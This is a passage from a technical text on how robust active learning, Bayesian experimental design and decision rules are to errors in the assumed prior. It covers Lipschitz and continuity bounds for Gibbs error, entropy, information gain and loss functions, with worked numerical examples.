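With two possible labels, maximum Gibbs error and least confidence both pick the example whose label probabilities are closest to 0.5. They can disagree when there are more labels. Suppose one example has two labels with probability 0.5 each, and another has one label with probability 0.55 and three with probability 0.15 each. Their Gibbs errors are 0.5 and 0.63, so maximum Gibbs error picks the second. Least confidence picks the first because its most likely label has probability 0.5, compared with 0.55 for the second.

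Both algorithms are α-approximate with α = 1 − 1/e. For least confidence, the 2014 proof by Cuong and colleagues starts from the gap, after some of the greedy policy's k queries, between what that policy has secured and the best guarantee that any policy with k queries can give. Running that best policy from scratch would close the whole gap, so at least one of its k queries must close at least 1/k of it. Queries yield diminishing returns, so making that query immediately would gain at least as much, and the greedy query gains at least as much as that one. After k greedy queries, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e. The guarantee is therefore better than 63% for small budgets, at 75% for two queries and 65% for ten.

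For maximum Gibbs error, Cuong, Lee and colleagues, in *Active Learning for Probabilistic Hypotheses Using the Maximum Gibbs Error Criterion*, obtained the same factor in 2013 from Golovin and Krause's average-case version of this argument. Putting α = 1 − 1/e into Theorems 1 and 2 gives

maximum Gibbs error: V_p0(A(p1)) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · max_π V_p0(π) − (4 − 2/e) · d

least confidence: W_p0(A(p1)) ≥ (1 − 1/e) · max_π W_p0(π) − (2 − 1/e) · d

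One of the 2016 paper's two further corollaries covers a batch version of maximum Gibbs error, which requests several labels at a time and receives none of them until the batch is complete. The factor in its guarantee is lower because the algorithm approximates twice, once in filling each batch greedily and once in choosing the sequence of batches. The guarantee is relative only to other batch policies.

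The other corollary allows for mistakes of different sizes. Version space reduction treats a labelling with one wrong label the same as one with twenty. The *generalised Gibbs error* algorithm instead uses a loss between labellings, such as the number of examples on which they differ. Its utility is the sum of p(h′) · loss(h′, h″) · p(h″) over all pairs of labellings in which the answers rule out at least one of the two. If no loss exceeds m, this utility is Lipschitz in the prior with L = 2m. The 2 arises because each term contains the prior twice, and we can change one factor at a time. The argument about the range of a function halves this constant as well.

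| Algorithm | Value | Fraction α | Published penalty per unit of distance | Sharper penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Gibbs error | Average | 0.63 | 3.26 | 1.63 |
| Batch maximum Gibbs error | Average | 0.47 | 2.94 | 1.47 |
| Least confidence | Worst | 0.63 | 1.63 | 0.82 |
| Generalised Gibbs error | Worst | 0.63 | 3.26m | 1.63m |

When d = 0, the penalties are zero and the theorems reduce to the original guarantees. So if no efficient algorithm can achieve a larger α when the prior is correct, none can achieve a larger α in these theorems either.

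### The six hypotheses again

In the example with six hypotheses, every exact procedure queried x1 under the counting utility and lost everything. We can see the effect of changing the utility by keeping the same two priors and using version space reduction instead.

From the label probabilities worked out earlier, the average-case value of x0 under the assumed prior is

1 − (1/2 + 2δ)² − (1/2 − 2δ)² = 1/2 − 8δ²

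and that of x1 is

1 − (1 − 4δ)² − 4δ² = 8δ − 20δ²

At δ = 0.001, where the distance is 0.008, the values are as follows.

| Query | Average, assumed prior | Worst, assumed prior | Average, true prior | Worst, true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x0 | 0.49999 | 0.498 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.00798 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

Every exact procedure now queries x0, which is the right choice under the true prior, so it loses nothing. The four negligible hypotheses still contribute, but only by their combined probability of 0.004.

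An earlier result on wrong priors does not cover this example. Golovin and Krause called robustness to incorrect priors a source of open problems and gave a partial answer. If the wrong prior makes a greedy policy misjudge the gain from each query by at most a factor a, the policy still achieves a fraction 1 − e^(−1/a) of the best average-case value, which is 39% at a = 2. To keep the misjudgment within this factor, they require the assumed probability of every hypothesis to be within fixed multiples of the true one. In the example, four hypotheses have true probability 0 and assumed probability δ, and no multiple of 0 is as large as δ. Theorem 1 still applies because it uses differences between probabilities instead of ratios.

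In the more realistic example of the 20 ranked scans, an allowance of one in a million for labelling errors moved the prior by at most 0.00004, yet under the counting utility an exact procedure could lose more than 80% of the attainable average. Under version space reduction, the best single query has an average utility of about 0.499. By Theorem 1 with α = 1, an exact procedure can lose at most 4 × 0.00004 = 0.00016, or about 0.03% of that average.

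### How close the assumed prior has to be

Two priors can be as far apart as 2, but these guarantees are informative only at small distances. If the best average-case value is 0.5, as in the six-hypothesis example, the guarantee for maximum Gibbs error is 0.316 − 3.26 · d, which reaches zero at a distance of about 0.097. Beyond that, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because every policy obtains at least zero. With the sharper constant, the bound reaches zero at about 0.19. Version space reduction never exceeds 1, so even in the most favourable problem the published guarantee is uninformative beyond 0.19 and the sharper one beyond 0.39.

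A procedure can still succeed when its guarantee is empty. For an exact procedure in the example, the published bound guarantees nothing beyond a distance of 0.125, and the sharper one nothing beyond 0.25. But x0 remains the better query under the assumed prior until δ reaches about 0.07, a distance of 0.56. Past that distance, the exact procedure switches to x1 and obtains nothing.

For exact procedures and version space reduction, neither constant in the sharper bounds can be any smaller. Suppose there are two scans on which tumours are rare. The assumed prior gives probability 0.998 to "no tumour in either", and 0.001 each to "tumour in A only" and "tumour in B only". The true prior gives the last two probabilities 0 and 0.002, so the distance between the priors is 0.002. The scans tie under the assumed prior, so an exact procedure may query A, and a minute change to that prior would force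 it to. Under the true prior, A is certain to be clear, so querying it gains nothing, while querying B gains 0.003992 on average and 0.002 in the worst case. The sharper bounds allow losses of 0.004 and 0.002 respectively.

This example also shows that a small loss can be the whole attainable value. The theorems limit the loss in absolute terms, so when the attainable value is about as small as the error in the prior, they don't rule out losing all of it. This is not fragility as defined earlier, because the loss shrinks to zero if we fix the true prior, with 0.003992 to gain, and bring the assumed prior closer to it. But anyone who looks for rare things needs a correspondingly accurate prior.

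At the other extreme, a value close to 1 can make the fraction α look like a stronger guarantee than it is. If all labellings of 20 scans are equally likely, two queries eliminate 75% of the probability. Two queries are therefore enough to meet a guarantee of 63% of the best value, even when the budget is ten.

The size of L matters as well as its existence. We can make the counting utility Lipschitz by replacing its cut-off with a steep ramp, so that an eliminated hypothesis h′ counts for p(h′)/τ when its probability p(h′) is below a small number τ, and for 1 otherwise. This utility is Lipschitz in the prior with L = 1/τ, so τ = 0.001 gives L = 1,000.

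With this utility, the six-hypothesis example at δ = 0.001 gives the same values as the plain count. All six hypotheses count in full under the assumed prior, so an exact procedure queries x1 and loses everything at a distance of 0.008. Theorem 2 allows this because its penalty, 2 × 1,000 × 0.008 = 16, exceeds the best value of 1. The ramp does help at distances below 0.002, which correspond to δ below τ/4. The worst-case value of x1 under the assumed prior, 4δ/τ, is then less than the value of 1 for x0, so the exact procedure makes the right choice. For a prior error of 0.01, the ramp and the jump give the same result.

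Theorem 2 gives an exact procedure a positive guarantee only if the distance is less than the best worst-case value divided by 2L. This ratio determines how accurate the prior must be, so checking that some L exists is not enough when choosing a utility. The ratio does not depend on the utility's units, because doubling every utility doubles both L and the best worst-case value.

### A Lipschitz condition near one prior

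The proofs compare the utility under only two priors, p0 and p1, which is why the theorems need the condition only near the true one. Cuong and colleagues make this precise. A utility is *locally Lipschitz* at p0 if there are constants L and r > 0 such that, for all S and h and every prior p at a distance of less than r from p0,

|f_p(S, h) − f_p0(S, h)| ≤ L · ‖p − p0‖

Theorems 1 and 2 and their corollaries then hold for every assumed prior within r of the true one. A utility may jump or become arbitrarily steep elsewhere without affecting these results.

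This version is hard to use because L and r both depend on the true prior, which the user does not know. But the two priors are interchangeable at this point in the proofs, so we can centre the condition on the assumed prior, p1, instead. If the utility is locally Lipschitz at p1 with radius r, the same guarantees hold whenever the true prior lies within r of p1. The user can check the condition at p1, but still has to judge how far away the true prior is.

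Suppose the utility is the count with threshold μ = 0.01, and the assumed prior in the four-hypothesis example gives h1 and h2 probability 0.487 each and h3 and h4 probability 0.013 each. The closest probability is 0.003 above the threshold, so all four hypotheses count under every true prior within twice that distance, 0.006, of the assumed prior. In that region L = 0, so an exact procedure loses none of the worst-case value.

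With μ = 0, the check rarely helps. No radius works if the assumed prior gives any labelling zero probability. Otherwise, the radius is twice the smallest probability the prior assigns. A pool of 20 scans has 1,048,576 possible labellings, so the smallest probability is at most about one in a million, and the prior would have to be accurate to within about 0.000002.

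## Utilities that are continuous but not Lipschitz: entropy and information gain

Shannon entropy, the most widely used measure of uncertainty, falls between the Lipschitz utilities and the counting utility. On a finite list of outcomes it is continuous, but its slope grows without bound as a probability approaches zero, so it is not Lipschitz.

### The same proof without a Lipschitz constant

The proofs of Theorems 1 and 2 use the Lipschitz condition only to show that the value of a fixed policy moves by at most C · d when the prior moves by d. Suppose we know only that it moves by at most ω(d), where ω(d) shrinks to zero with d. Mathematicians call such a function a *modulus of continuity*. The rest of the proof works as before, and an α-approximate procedure satisfies

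V_p0(A(p1)) ≥ α · max_π V_p0(π) − (1 + α) · ω(d)

The worst-case version is the same with W in place of V. The loss can therefore vanish as the prior improves even without the Lipschitz condition, but the condition affects how fast this happens. If ω(d) = d, an exact procedure loses at most 0.02 when the prior is within 0.01 of the truth. If ω(d) is the square root of d, the same guarantee requires a prior within 0.0001 of the truth.

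On a finite pool, continuity gives a stronger result for any one true prior. There are finitely many policies, so every suboptimal policy falls short of the optimum by at least some gap g > 0. An exact procedure loses at most 2ω(d), so it returns an optimal policy whenever 2ω(d) < g. But g depends on the true prior and can be tiny, so someone who does not know that prior still has to rely on ω.

The loss from a wrong prior can therefore behave in three ways as the error in the prior shrinks. With version space reduction, the loss is at most proportional to the error. With entropy on a finite list, it goes to zero but can do so more slowly than the error. With the counting utility, it can stay at a fixed size however small the error becomes.

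### Entropy on a finite list of answers

The *Shannon entropy* of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ_i p_i · log2 p_i

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. To use entropy in active learning, we set the utility f_p(S, h) to −log2 of the prior probability of the labellings that agree with h on S. The average-case value of a policy is then the entropy of the answers it receives.

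Cuong and colleagues describe the *maximum entropy* algorithm as a greedy attempt to maximise this value, but point out that, unlike maximum Gibbs error, it does not achieve any constant fraction α of the optimum. The results below therefore concern procedures that maximise entropy exactly, which the greedy algorithm does when the budget is one query.

This utility breaks both assumptions of Theorem 1, because it is infinite for a labelling with probability zero. However, the average weights each utility by its probability, and p · log2(1/p) goes to zero with p. The modulus argument needs only the average to be continuous. The average is still steep near zero. Raising a probability from zero to one in a million adds about 20 times that increase to the sum, and raising it from zero to one in a billion adds about 30 times the increase.

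Audenaert, in *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy*, proved the best possible bound on the change in entropy. For two distributions on N outcomes with total variation distance T,

|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ T · log2(N − 1) + h(T)

where h(T) is the *binary entropy*, the entropy of an event with probability T. Both terms go to zero with T, so entropy is continuous for any fixed N.

*Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (Sason, 2012) gives a short proof. It draws an outcome X from p and an outcome Y from q jointly, so that they agree as often as possible and differ with probability exactly T. The difference H(X) − H(Y) is at most the uncertainty that remains about X once we know Y. Removing that uncertainty requires learning whether X differs from Y, which takes at most h(T) bits. If they differ, which happens with probability T, we must also learn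 which of the other N − 1 outcomes X is, and that takes at most log2(N − 1) bits.

Two priors at an ℓ1 distance of d have a total variation distance of d/2, and the answers that a policy receives cannot differ more than the priors do. If the policy can receive at most N different sequences of answers, we can therefore take

ω(d) = (d/2) · log2(N − 1) + h(d/2)

as long as d/2 is at most 1 − 1/N. With k yes/no queries, N is 2^k, so the logarithm is a little less than k and the bound grows with the budget.

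In the example with six hypotheses and δ = 0.001, the three utilities score the queries as follows under the assumed prior.

| Utility | x0 | x1 | x1 as a share of x0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of hypotheses | 2.992 | 4.004 | 134% |
| Entropy, in bits | 0.99999 | 0.0456 | 4.6% |
| Version space reduction | 0.49999 | 0.00798 | 1.6% |

An exact entropy maximiser queries x0, the right choice. Entropy gives the four negligible hypotheses more weight than version space reduction does, but far too little for them to determine which query is chosen. The entropy maximiser also tolerates a smaller error, since as δ grows it switches to the wrong query at a distance of about 0.33, compared with 0.56 for version space reduction.

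The score of x1 changes by as much as the inequality allows. The true distribution of its answers is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the assumed distribution is (0.996, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001). Audenaert uses a pair of this form to show that the bound is tight: one distribution puts all its probability on one outcome, and the other spreads a small part of it evenly over the rest.

The slower rate also affects actual losses. In the earlier example of two scans with a total tumour probability of 0.002, an exact procedure may query A and gain nothing. It then loses the entropy of B's label, 0.0208 bits, which is about 10 times the distance of 0.002 between the priors. If the probability is 0.000002, the loss is about 20 times the distance. No constant multiple of the distance bounds the loss in every such case, although the loss itself shrinks to zero as the probability does.

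The worst-case value of entropy is Lipschitz in the prior, with constant N/(2 ln 2), even though the utility itself is not. The lowest utility belongs to the most probable sequence of answers, which has probability at least 1/N, so the steep part of the logarithm near zero doesn't affect the worst-case value.

*Shannon Entropy Estimation in ∞-Alphabets from Convergence Results* (Silva, 2017) shows that if the assumed distribution allows nothing that the true one rules out, the entropy changes by at most (log2(1/m) + 1.44/m) · T, where m is the smallest positive probability in the true distribution. Because this bound is proportional to T, the infinite slope matters in the average case only when the assumed prior gives some probability to an answer that cannot occur. The counting utility at μ = 0 also fails under such priors, but with entropy the loss is limited. In the example of the 20 ranked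 scans, an exact procedure that maximises the entropy of the first answer loses at most 0.0007 bits out of 0.998.

### Infinitely many possible answers

The bound contains log2(N − 1), so it fails when the list of answers is infinite. Yeung (2019) points out in *Refinement of Two Fundamental Tools in Information Theory* that entropy itself is discontinuous at every distribution when there are infinitely many outcomes, although standard texts, including one by Yeung, describe it as continuous.

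To see the discontinuity, start with a distribution in which the answer is certain to be 0. Move a small probability T away from 0 and spread it evenly over 2^(2/T) other answers. The new distribution has entropy

T · (2/T) + h(T) = 2 + h(T)

As T shrinks, the distribution approaches certainty but its entropy approaches 2 bits. Spreading the probability over 2^(1/T²) answers would make the entropy grow without limit. We can do the same to any starting distribution by mixing in a small amount of another distribution that is spread widely enough.

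Now let a program choose between two queries. The answer to the first is a fair coin toss, worth 1 bit under both priors. The answer to the second is a whole number, which is always 0 under the true prior and has the distribution just described under the assumed prior. An exact entropy maximiser picks the second query for every T, because that query scores more than 2 bits under the assumed prior, but it gains no information under the true prior. The distance between the priors is 2T, so the procedure loses the whole attainable bit however close the priors are. As in the six-hypothesis example under the counting utility, the failure doesn't depend on a tie, and no choice of constants makes the guarantee hold.

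A stricter measure of closeness does not necessarily help. Silva reports that Ho and Yeung showed in 2009 that entropy can fail to converge even when the distributions converge in *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, written D(p‖q), which is the average under p of log(p/q). In the example, the divergence of the true prior from the assumed one is log2(1/(1 − T)), only 0.0145 bits at T = 0.01.

The example needs about 10^60 answers at T = 0.01, but real problems can have that many. A free-text reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 2^1561 possible values. Entropy is continuous on this finite set, but by Audenaert's bound, a prior error that puts a probability of 0.001 on arbitrary text could still add about 1.6 bits.

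Additional information about the outcomes can restore continuity. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) proves that if the outcomes are whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) with a mean of at most E, entropy changes by at most h(T) + E · h(T/E), for T up to E/(E + 1). For E = 10 and T = 0.01, the bound is 0.195 bits. The bound does not rule out the collapsing example because the assumed mean there is astronomically large. For distributions with finitely many possible outcomes, Silva shows that entropy converges exactly when the sum of p · log(1/p) over the outcomes with zero probability under the true distribution goes to zero.

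### Expected information gain

Bayesian experimental design extends this kind of choice to experiments with noisy results, such as choosing where to place a limited number of sensors. Designs are usually scored by their *expected information gain*, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. When the truth determines the result, as in the active learning examples, this gain equals the entropy of the result.

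An argument like Sason's shows how a wrong prior affects it. Two priors with total variation distance T have a common part of weight 1 − T, and each has a remainder of weight T. The information gain under such a mixture is at least the weighted average of the gains under its two parts. It exceeds that average by at most h(T), the most we could learn about which part the truth came from. The common part contributes equally under both priors, so

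|gain under p0 − gain under p1| ≤ T · I_max + h(T)

where I_max is the largest expected information gain that the experiment could have under any prior. An experiment with N possible results has an I_max of at most log2 N. Results can also be continuous. If a sensor's signal stays within 10 standard deviations of the noise on either side of zero, and the noise is Gaussian, I_max is at most 3.33 bits. A total variation distance of 0.01 then changes the expected information gain by at most 0.114 bits. If I_max is infinite, the bound gives nothing, and the example with whole numbers shows that a collapse is possible.

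In *Stability Estimates for the Expected Utility in Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, Duong, Helin and Rojo-Garcia (2022) keep the prior fixed and replace the *likelihood*, the probability of each result given the truth, with an approximation that is easier to compute. They assume that the divergence between the two likelihoods, averaged over the prior, is at most a constant times ψ, with the same constant for every design. They also assume a bound on the average squared logarithm of the ratio between the likelihood of a result and its overall probability. The error in expected information gain is then at most a constant times the square root of ψ, again with the same constant for every design.

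A simple example in the paper shows that the square root is the best possible rate. The measurement is the unknown multiplied by a factor, plus Gaussian noise, and the approximation uses a slightly different factor. The error in the information gain is roughly proportional to the error in the factor, while the divergence is proportional to its square. If the true factor is 1 and the approximate one is 1.1, the gain is wrong by 0.050 and the average divergence is 0.005, in units based on natural logarithms. The square root therefore comes from the way the theorem measures the error in the likelihood. With Gaussian noise, the theorem's bound on the loss is proportional to the typical error in the predicted measurement, which is as good as a Lipschitz bound. In a numerical test with a curve approximated by straight segments, both errors fell in inverse proportion to the square of the number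 of segments, as expected from the theory.

### Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Helin, Marzouk and Rojo-Garcia (2026), in *Bayesian optimal experimental design with Wasserstein information criteria*, replace information gain with the expected Wasserstein distance between prior and posterior, which measures how far probability has to move rather than how much its density changes. One of their reasons is that information gain grows without limit as one component of the unknown becomes known exactly. In an imaging problem, information gain could favour a design that reconstructs a single pixel perfectly but leaves the rest of the picture uncertain.

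They prove that a change in the prior changes this score by at most

W1 + K · W2

where W1 and W2 are two versions of the Wasserstein distance between the priors. W1 averages the distance that probability moves, and W2 is the square root of the average squared distance. The result requires Gaussian noise and a predicted measurement that is Lipschitz in the unknown, with a constant L1 in units of the noise. Both priors must also have thin tails: the average of exp(L2 · ‖x‖²) must be finite for some L2 that is large enough for L1² to be less than about 0.37 · L2.

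That last condition is demanding. If we measure a number directly and our prior for it is Gaussian, the condition holds only when the standard deviation of the noise is more than 2.3 times that of the prior, so the theorem then covers only measurements much less precise than the prior. The condition is easier to satisfy when the unknown has a bounded range, because any L2 is then allowed. For the version of the score built on squared distances, Helin and colleagues have only a partial result, because their bound still contains the average distance between the two posteriors and they know of no general way to control it.

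*Beyond Expected Information Gain* (Wu, Liang and Yang, 2026) extends the approach to *integral probability metrics*. Such a metric is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over a chosen class of test functions. Functions with values between −1 and 1 give the ℓ1 distance, and functions with slope at most 1 give W1. *Maximum mean discrepancy* uses functions built from a measure of similarity between points, and these functions are bounded for the usual similarity measures. *Energy distance* compares the average distance between points from different distributions with the average distance between points from the same one.

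They prove that the score changes by at most a constant times the metric's distance between the priors, so the score is Lipschitz in the prior under that metric. The likelihood must fit the metric in two ways. For almost every result, the likelihood as a function of the unknown must be a multiple of a test function, after subtracting a constant where the metric requires it. Multiplying any test function by the likelihood must also give a multiple of a test function. Wu and colleagues verify both conditions for all three metrics when a number in a bounded interval is measured with Gaussian noise. The constant in the bound can differ between designs, so a guarantee about the chosen design needs a single constant that holds for all of them.

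Wu and colleagues argue that criteria based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence have no comparable guarantee, and Helin and colleagues know of none for expected information gain. The bound T · I_max + h(T) provides such a guarantee when the experiment can yield only limited information. But it does not help in the case that most interests both groups, where a finite sample of points replaces a continuous prior, because the total variation distance is then 1 however large the sample is. The Wasserstein distance does shrink as the sample grows.

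Wu and colleagues also object that the divergence between a continuous prior and a finite sample is undefined. This is a good reason not to use the divergence as a distance between priors, but the information gain is still defined because it compares each prior with its own posterior. For a sample of n equally likely points, the gain is at most log2 n.

### A noisy estimate of a stable utility

A utility can also look unstable because its estimates are poor. Wu and colleagues illustrate the fragility of the Kullback–Leibler divergence with an experiment on contaminated data. They compare a standard Gaussian with a copy that has 1% of its probability moved to a narrow peak around 10. They draw repeated samples and estimate the distance between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and with other measures. In samples of 1,000, the estimated divergence depends almost entirely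 on how many points come from the peak, and it rises almost linearly with that number. The estimates of the other measures respond more smoothly.

The two distributions stay fixed, so the variation comes from sampling and not from a change in the prior. The contrast with W1 is also weaker than it looks, because one extra point from the peak shifts either estimate by about a tenth of the true value. The divergence calculated from the exact densities is about 0.46, and each extra point adds about 0.047 to its sample average. The true W1 distance is about 0.1, and each extra point adds about 0.01.

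The location of the peak matters more. Moving it from 10 to 100 raises the divergence from 0.46 to about 50 and W1 from 0.1 to about 1, even though the contamination stays at 1%. A metric with bounded test functions cannot grow this way. This difference comes from the measures themselves, so a better estimator would not remove it. But expected information gain averages over the posteriors that the experiment can produce, and a limit on I_max keeps it from growing this way too.

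Two further tests by Wu and colleagues show that a poor estimator can cause large errors by itself. In a problem with 64 unknowns and Gaussian noise, the exact information gain of one design is 262, but a standard simulation method estimated it at 134,000. The exact gain follows a smooth formula, so the utility did not cause the error. In the other test, each design observes the squares of 8 of 32 unknowns, which hides their signs. The posterior had two peaks, and an approximation that allowed only one ranked the least informative of five designs first. Even with a correct prior, this mistake would lead to choosing a design with a gain of 2.12 instead of 21.09.

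Conversely, one can estimate a discontinuous utility successfully. Silva describes a result by Antos and Kontoyiannis on the simplest estimate of entropy, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. This estimate converges to the right value for every distribution with finite entropy, even when there are infinitely many possible answers. Observed frequencies never give probability to an answer that cannot occur, so they avoid the changes that made entropy jump in the example. But no rate of convergence holds for all distributions, so the result does not show how large a sample is enough.

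### Stable values and stable choices

A large change in the utility's value may leave the best design unchanged. Wu and colleagues work through a trial that divides ten observations between two versions of a product, A and B, to learn the difference between their average results. The prior standard deviations are 5 for A and 1.8 for B, and the best division is five each, both by information gain and by the Wasserstein score. If we raise A's standard deviation to 50, the information gain of the best design rises from 2.15 to 4.39, but the best division is still five each, because the wider prior raises the gain of every division by almost the same amount.

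The chosen design can also change abruptly when the designs' values barely change. If two designs are almost equally good, a tiny change in the prior can reverse their order, and the designs may be otherwise completely different. By the modulus argument, an exact procedure loses at most 2ω(d) in value from such a switch. Duong and colleagues prove a similar result for approximate likelihoods, also assuming that the likelihood is continuous in the design. As the approximation improves, the chosen designs need not converge, but the limit of any convergent subsequence is optimal for the true likelihood.

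Wu and colleagues test choices directly in a model of a user's preferences with 81 candidate designs. They keep every second, fourth, sixth or eighth candidate, pick the best of those left, and measure the loss as a share of the utility's full range. With every eighth candidate, the average loss is 23% for information gain, 20% for the squared maximum mean discrepancy, 15% for energy distance and 5% for W1. With every second candidate, the loss is 2% for information gain, 7% for energy distance and 8% for the squared maximum mean discrepancy.

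This test uses the correct prior and likelihood throughout, so it measures sensitivity to a coarse search, not to a wrong prior. It also measures each criterion's losses by that same criterion, so a utility that is nearly flat around its maximum will show small losses even if the designs chosen with it are less informative by other measures.

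## Payoffs that do not depend on the prior

In ordinary expected utility theory, the payoff u(a, s) of an action a in a state s does not depend on the prior, so it is Lipschitz in the prior with L = 0. The prior p supplies only the weights in the expected utility:

U_p(a) = Σ_s p(s) · u(a, s)

This expression is linear in p, so an action's expected utility under a prior halfway between two others is halfway between its expected utilities under those two. If the payoffs are also bounded, linearity rules out fragility to small changes in the prior.

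### The loss when payoffs are bounded

Let a1 be the best action under the assumed prior and a0 the best under the true one. Choosing a1 loses

Σ_s p0(s) · [u(a0, s) − u(a1, s)]

If we weight the same differences by p1 instead, the sum is zero or negative, because no action beats a1 under the assumed prior. Subtracting that sum can only raise the total, so

loss ≤ Σ_s [p0(s) − p1(s)] · [u(a0, s) − u(a1, s)]

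If every payoff lies between 0 and M, any two payoffs differ by at most M, so the loss is at most M · d, where d is again the ℓ1 distance between the priors. This matches the bound in Theorem 1 for an exact procedure, with L = 0 and M/2 in place of M.

The constant cannot be smaller. Suppose one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads and another pays 100 if it lands tails. The assumed prior gives each side probability 0.5, while the true prior gives heads 0.49 and tails 0.51. The bets tie under the assumed prior, so an exact procedure may bet on heads. Under the true prior, that bet is worth 49 and the bet on tails is worth 51, so the procedure loses 2, which is 100 times the distance of 0.02 between the priors.

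The argument does not involve comparing neighbouring states, so a payoff may jump from one state to the next, as it does when a lorry slightly over 40 tonnes brings down the bridge. It also works for infinitely many states. But the bound is useful only if M is small enough. If everyday stakes are around 1 and one possible disaster means a loss of a million, the bound is too loose to help unless the prior is accurate to about one part in a million. Payoffs that add up over many steps also raise M.

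A small error in the prior can therefore do lasting damage only if the payoffs are unbounded or the criterion depends on which states have positive probability.

### A gamble without a limit

Suppose a safe act always yields utility 1, and a gamble yields 1/ε² in one rare state and 0 otherwise. The rare state has true probability ε and assumed probability 0, so the priors are 2ε apart. The gamble's expected utility is 0 under the assumed prior, so an exact procedure chooses the safe act. Under the true prior, however, the gamble's expected utility is ε · 1/ε² = 1/ε. If ε = 0.001, the procedure gets 1 instead of an expected 1,000.

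For any one ε, the payoffs are bounded by M = 1/ε², and the loss of 1/ε − 1 is within the bound M · d = 2/ε. But as ε shrinks, M grows faster than the distance d shrinks. A single problem can include all these cases if the states are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the gamble pays n² in state n. No finite M then bounds the payoffs in every state.

In that problem, the opposite error also loses everything. Suppose the true prior puts all its probability on state 0, and the assumed prior moves 1/n of it to state n. Under the assumed prior, the gamble has an expected payoff of n, so for n of 2 or more an exact procedure takes it and gets 0 instead of the safe 1. The loss stays the same as n grows, even though the true prior is fixed and the distance between the two priors, 2/n, shrinks to zero. This is fragility as defined at the start, and it occurs without a tie and with a payoff that does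 not depend on the prior.

The bound on the loss contains only differences in payoff between actions, so anything the action cannot affect cancels out. Unbounded payoffs therefore do not always make a decision fragile to small changes in the prior. A farmer choosing between two insurance policies may have an income with no upper limit, but the bound depends only on how much better off one policy can leave the farmer than the other in any one state.

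### Squared error and absolute error

Estimation gives the standard examples. Someone must guess an unknown number θ and suffers a loss that depends on how far the guess D is from θ. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) ask which combinations of a loss function and an opinion H about θ tolerate small errors. They take two sequences of priors that both converge to H, one serving as the true prior and the other as the assumed prior. For each pair, they pick a decision within ε of the best under the assumed prior and compute its excess loss under the true one. The combination is *strongly stable* if this excess vanishes as the priors converge and ε then goes to zero, however one picks the near-optimal decisions. It is *weakly stable* if the excess vanishes for some way of picking them. The choice among near-optimal decisions can matter in the same way as tie-breaking in the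 four-hypothesis example, where an exact procedure lost everything or nothing depending on how it broke a tie.

Their definition also allows the loss function to be slightly wrong, but they prove that this makes no difference. If the assumed loss function is off by at most η everywhere, every decision's expected loss is off by at most η too.

Squared error, (θ − D)², is the most common loss function in statistics, and on the whole real line it is unstable for every prior with a finite variance. The expected squared error of a guess D is the variance of θ plus the squared distance from D to the mean of θ. The best guess is therefore the mean, and the squared distance is the extra loss from any other guess. Suppose the assumed prior is H, with mean μ, and the true prior is H with a fraction 1/n of its probability moved to the point n. The true mean differs from μ by 1 − μ/n, so the extra loss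 from guessing μ tends to 1 as n grows, even though the ℓ1 distance between the priors is at most 2/n.

*Robust Bayesian Choice* (Stanca, 2023) instead places the stray probability at the point n². The means then differ by about n, and the extra loss grows roughly as n².

These figures look less alarming when compared with the unavoidable loss. Stray probability far from the rest also increases the variance, which adds to the loss of even a perfectly informed guesser. The table starts with an opinion that has mean 0 and variance 1, and moves 1% of its probability to a distant point in one of the two priors.

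| Prior containing the stray 1% | Its position | Extra loss | Unavoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100 | 1 | 99.99 |
| True | 10,000 | 10,000 | 990,001 |
| Assumed | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Assumed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

When the true prior contains the stray probability, the extra loss is about 1% of the unavoidable loss wherever the point lies. For a stray probability t, it is at most t/(1 − t) of the unavoidable loss. So in the example Kadane and Chuang use to prove instability, stability fails in absolute terms but not in proportional terms. When the assumed prior contains the stray probability, stability fails in proportional terms too. A guesser who wrongly assumes a 1% chance of 10,000 will guess 100 and incur 10,001 times the unavoidable loss.

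Absolute error, |θ − D|, is also unbounded, yet it is strongly stable for every opinion under which its expected value is finite, because the absolute errors of two guesses D and D′ never differ by more than |D − D′|, however extreme θ is. Their squared errors differ by (D′ − D)(2θ − D − D′), which grows without limit as θ does. The best guess under absolute error is the median, and a stray 1% of probability barely moves it. If the opinion in the table is Gaussian, the median shifts by 0.013 and the extra loss is about 0.00006, whether the stray point is at 100 or at 10,000 and whichever prior contains it.

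The result extends to losses that penalize overestimates and underestimates at different rates, and to the absolute error raised to a power between 0 and 1. But slow growth alone does not ensure stability. Kadane and Chuang also construct unstable losses that grow no faster than linearly, including one that is capped on one side.

Kadane and Chuang also prove that a bounded loss is strongly stable with every opinion if it is continuous in the state, uniformly over decisions, that is, if a small enough change in the state changes the loss only slightly for all decisions at once. Under ℓ1 distance, boundedness alone would be enough, as the linear argument showed. They need continuity because, under their notion of convergence, probability can also move to neighbouring states.

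Squared error becomes stable if θ and D must both lie in a bounded interval. If the interval has length R, the two means differ by at most R · d/2, so the extra loss is at most R²d²/4, which shrinks faster than d as d goes to 0. But this bound guarantees a small extra loss only when d is small compared with 1/R. With R = 100 and d = 0.02, the bound is still 1, the same as the extra loss in the table.

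### Continuity of the best attainable value

Kihlstrom (1971) studied this question in *The Use of Approximate Prior Distributions in a Bayesian Decision Model*, before the term "stable" was in use. The paper considers priors that converge in the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. It gives conditions under which the decisions chosen under the approximate priors converge to the best decision, and their expected values under the limiting prior converge to the best value. Some conditions of this kind are necessary. If the assumed prior puts a stray probability of 1/n at the point n, the largest gap is at most 1/n, but the guess under squared error is off by 1.

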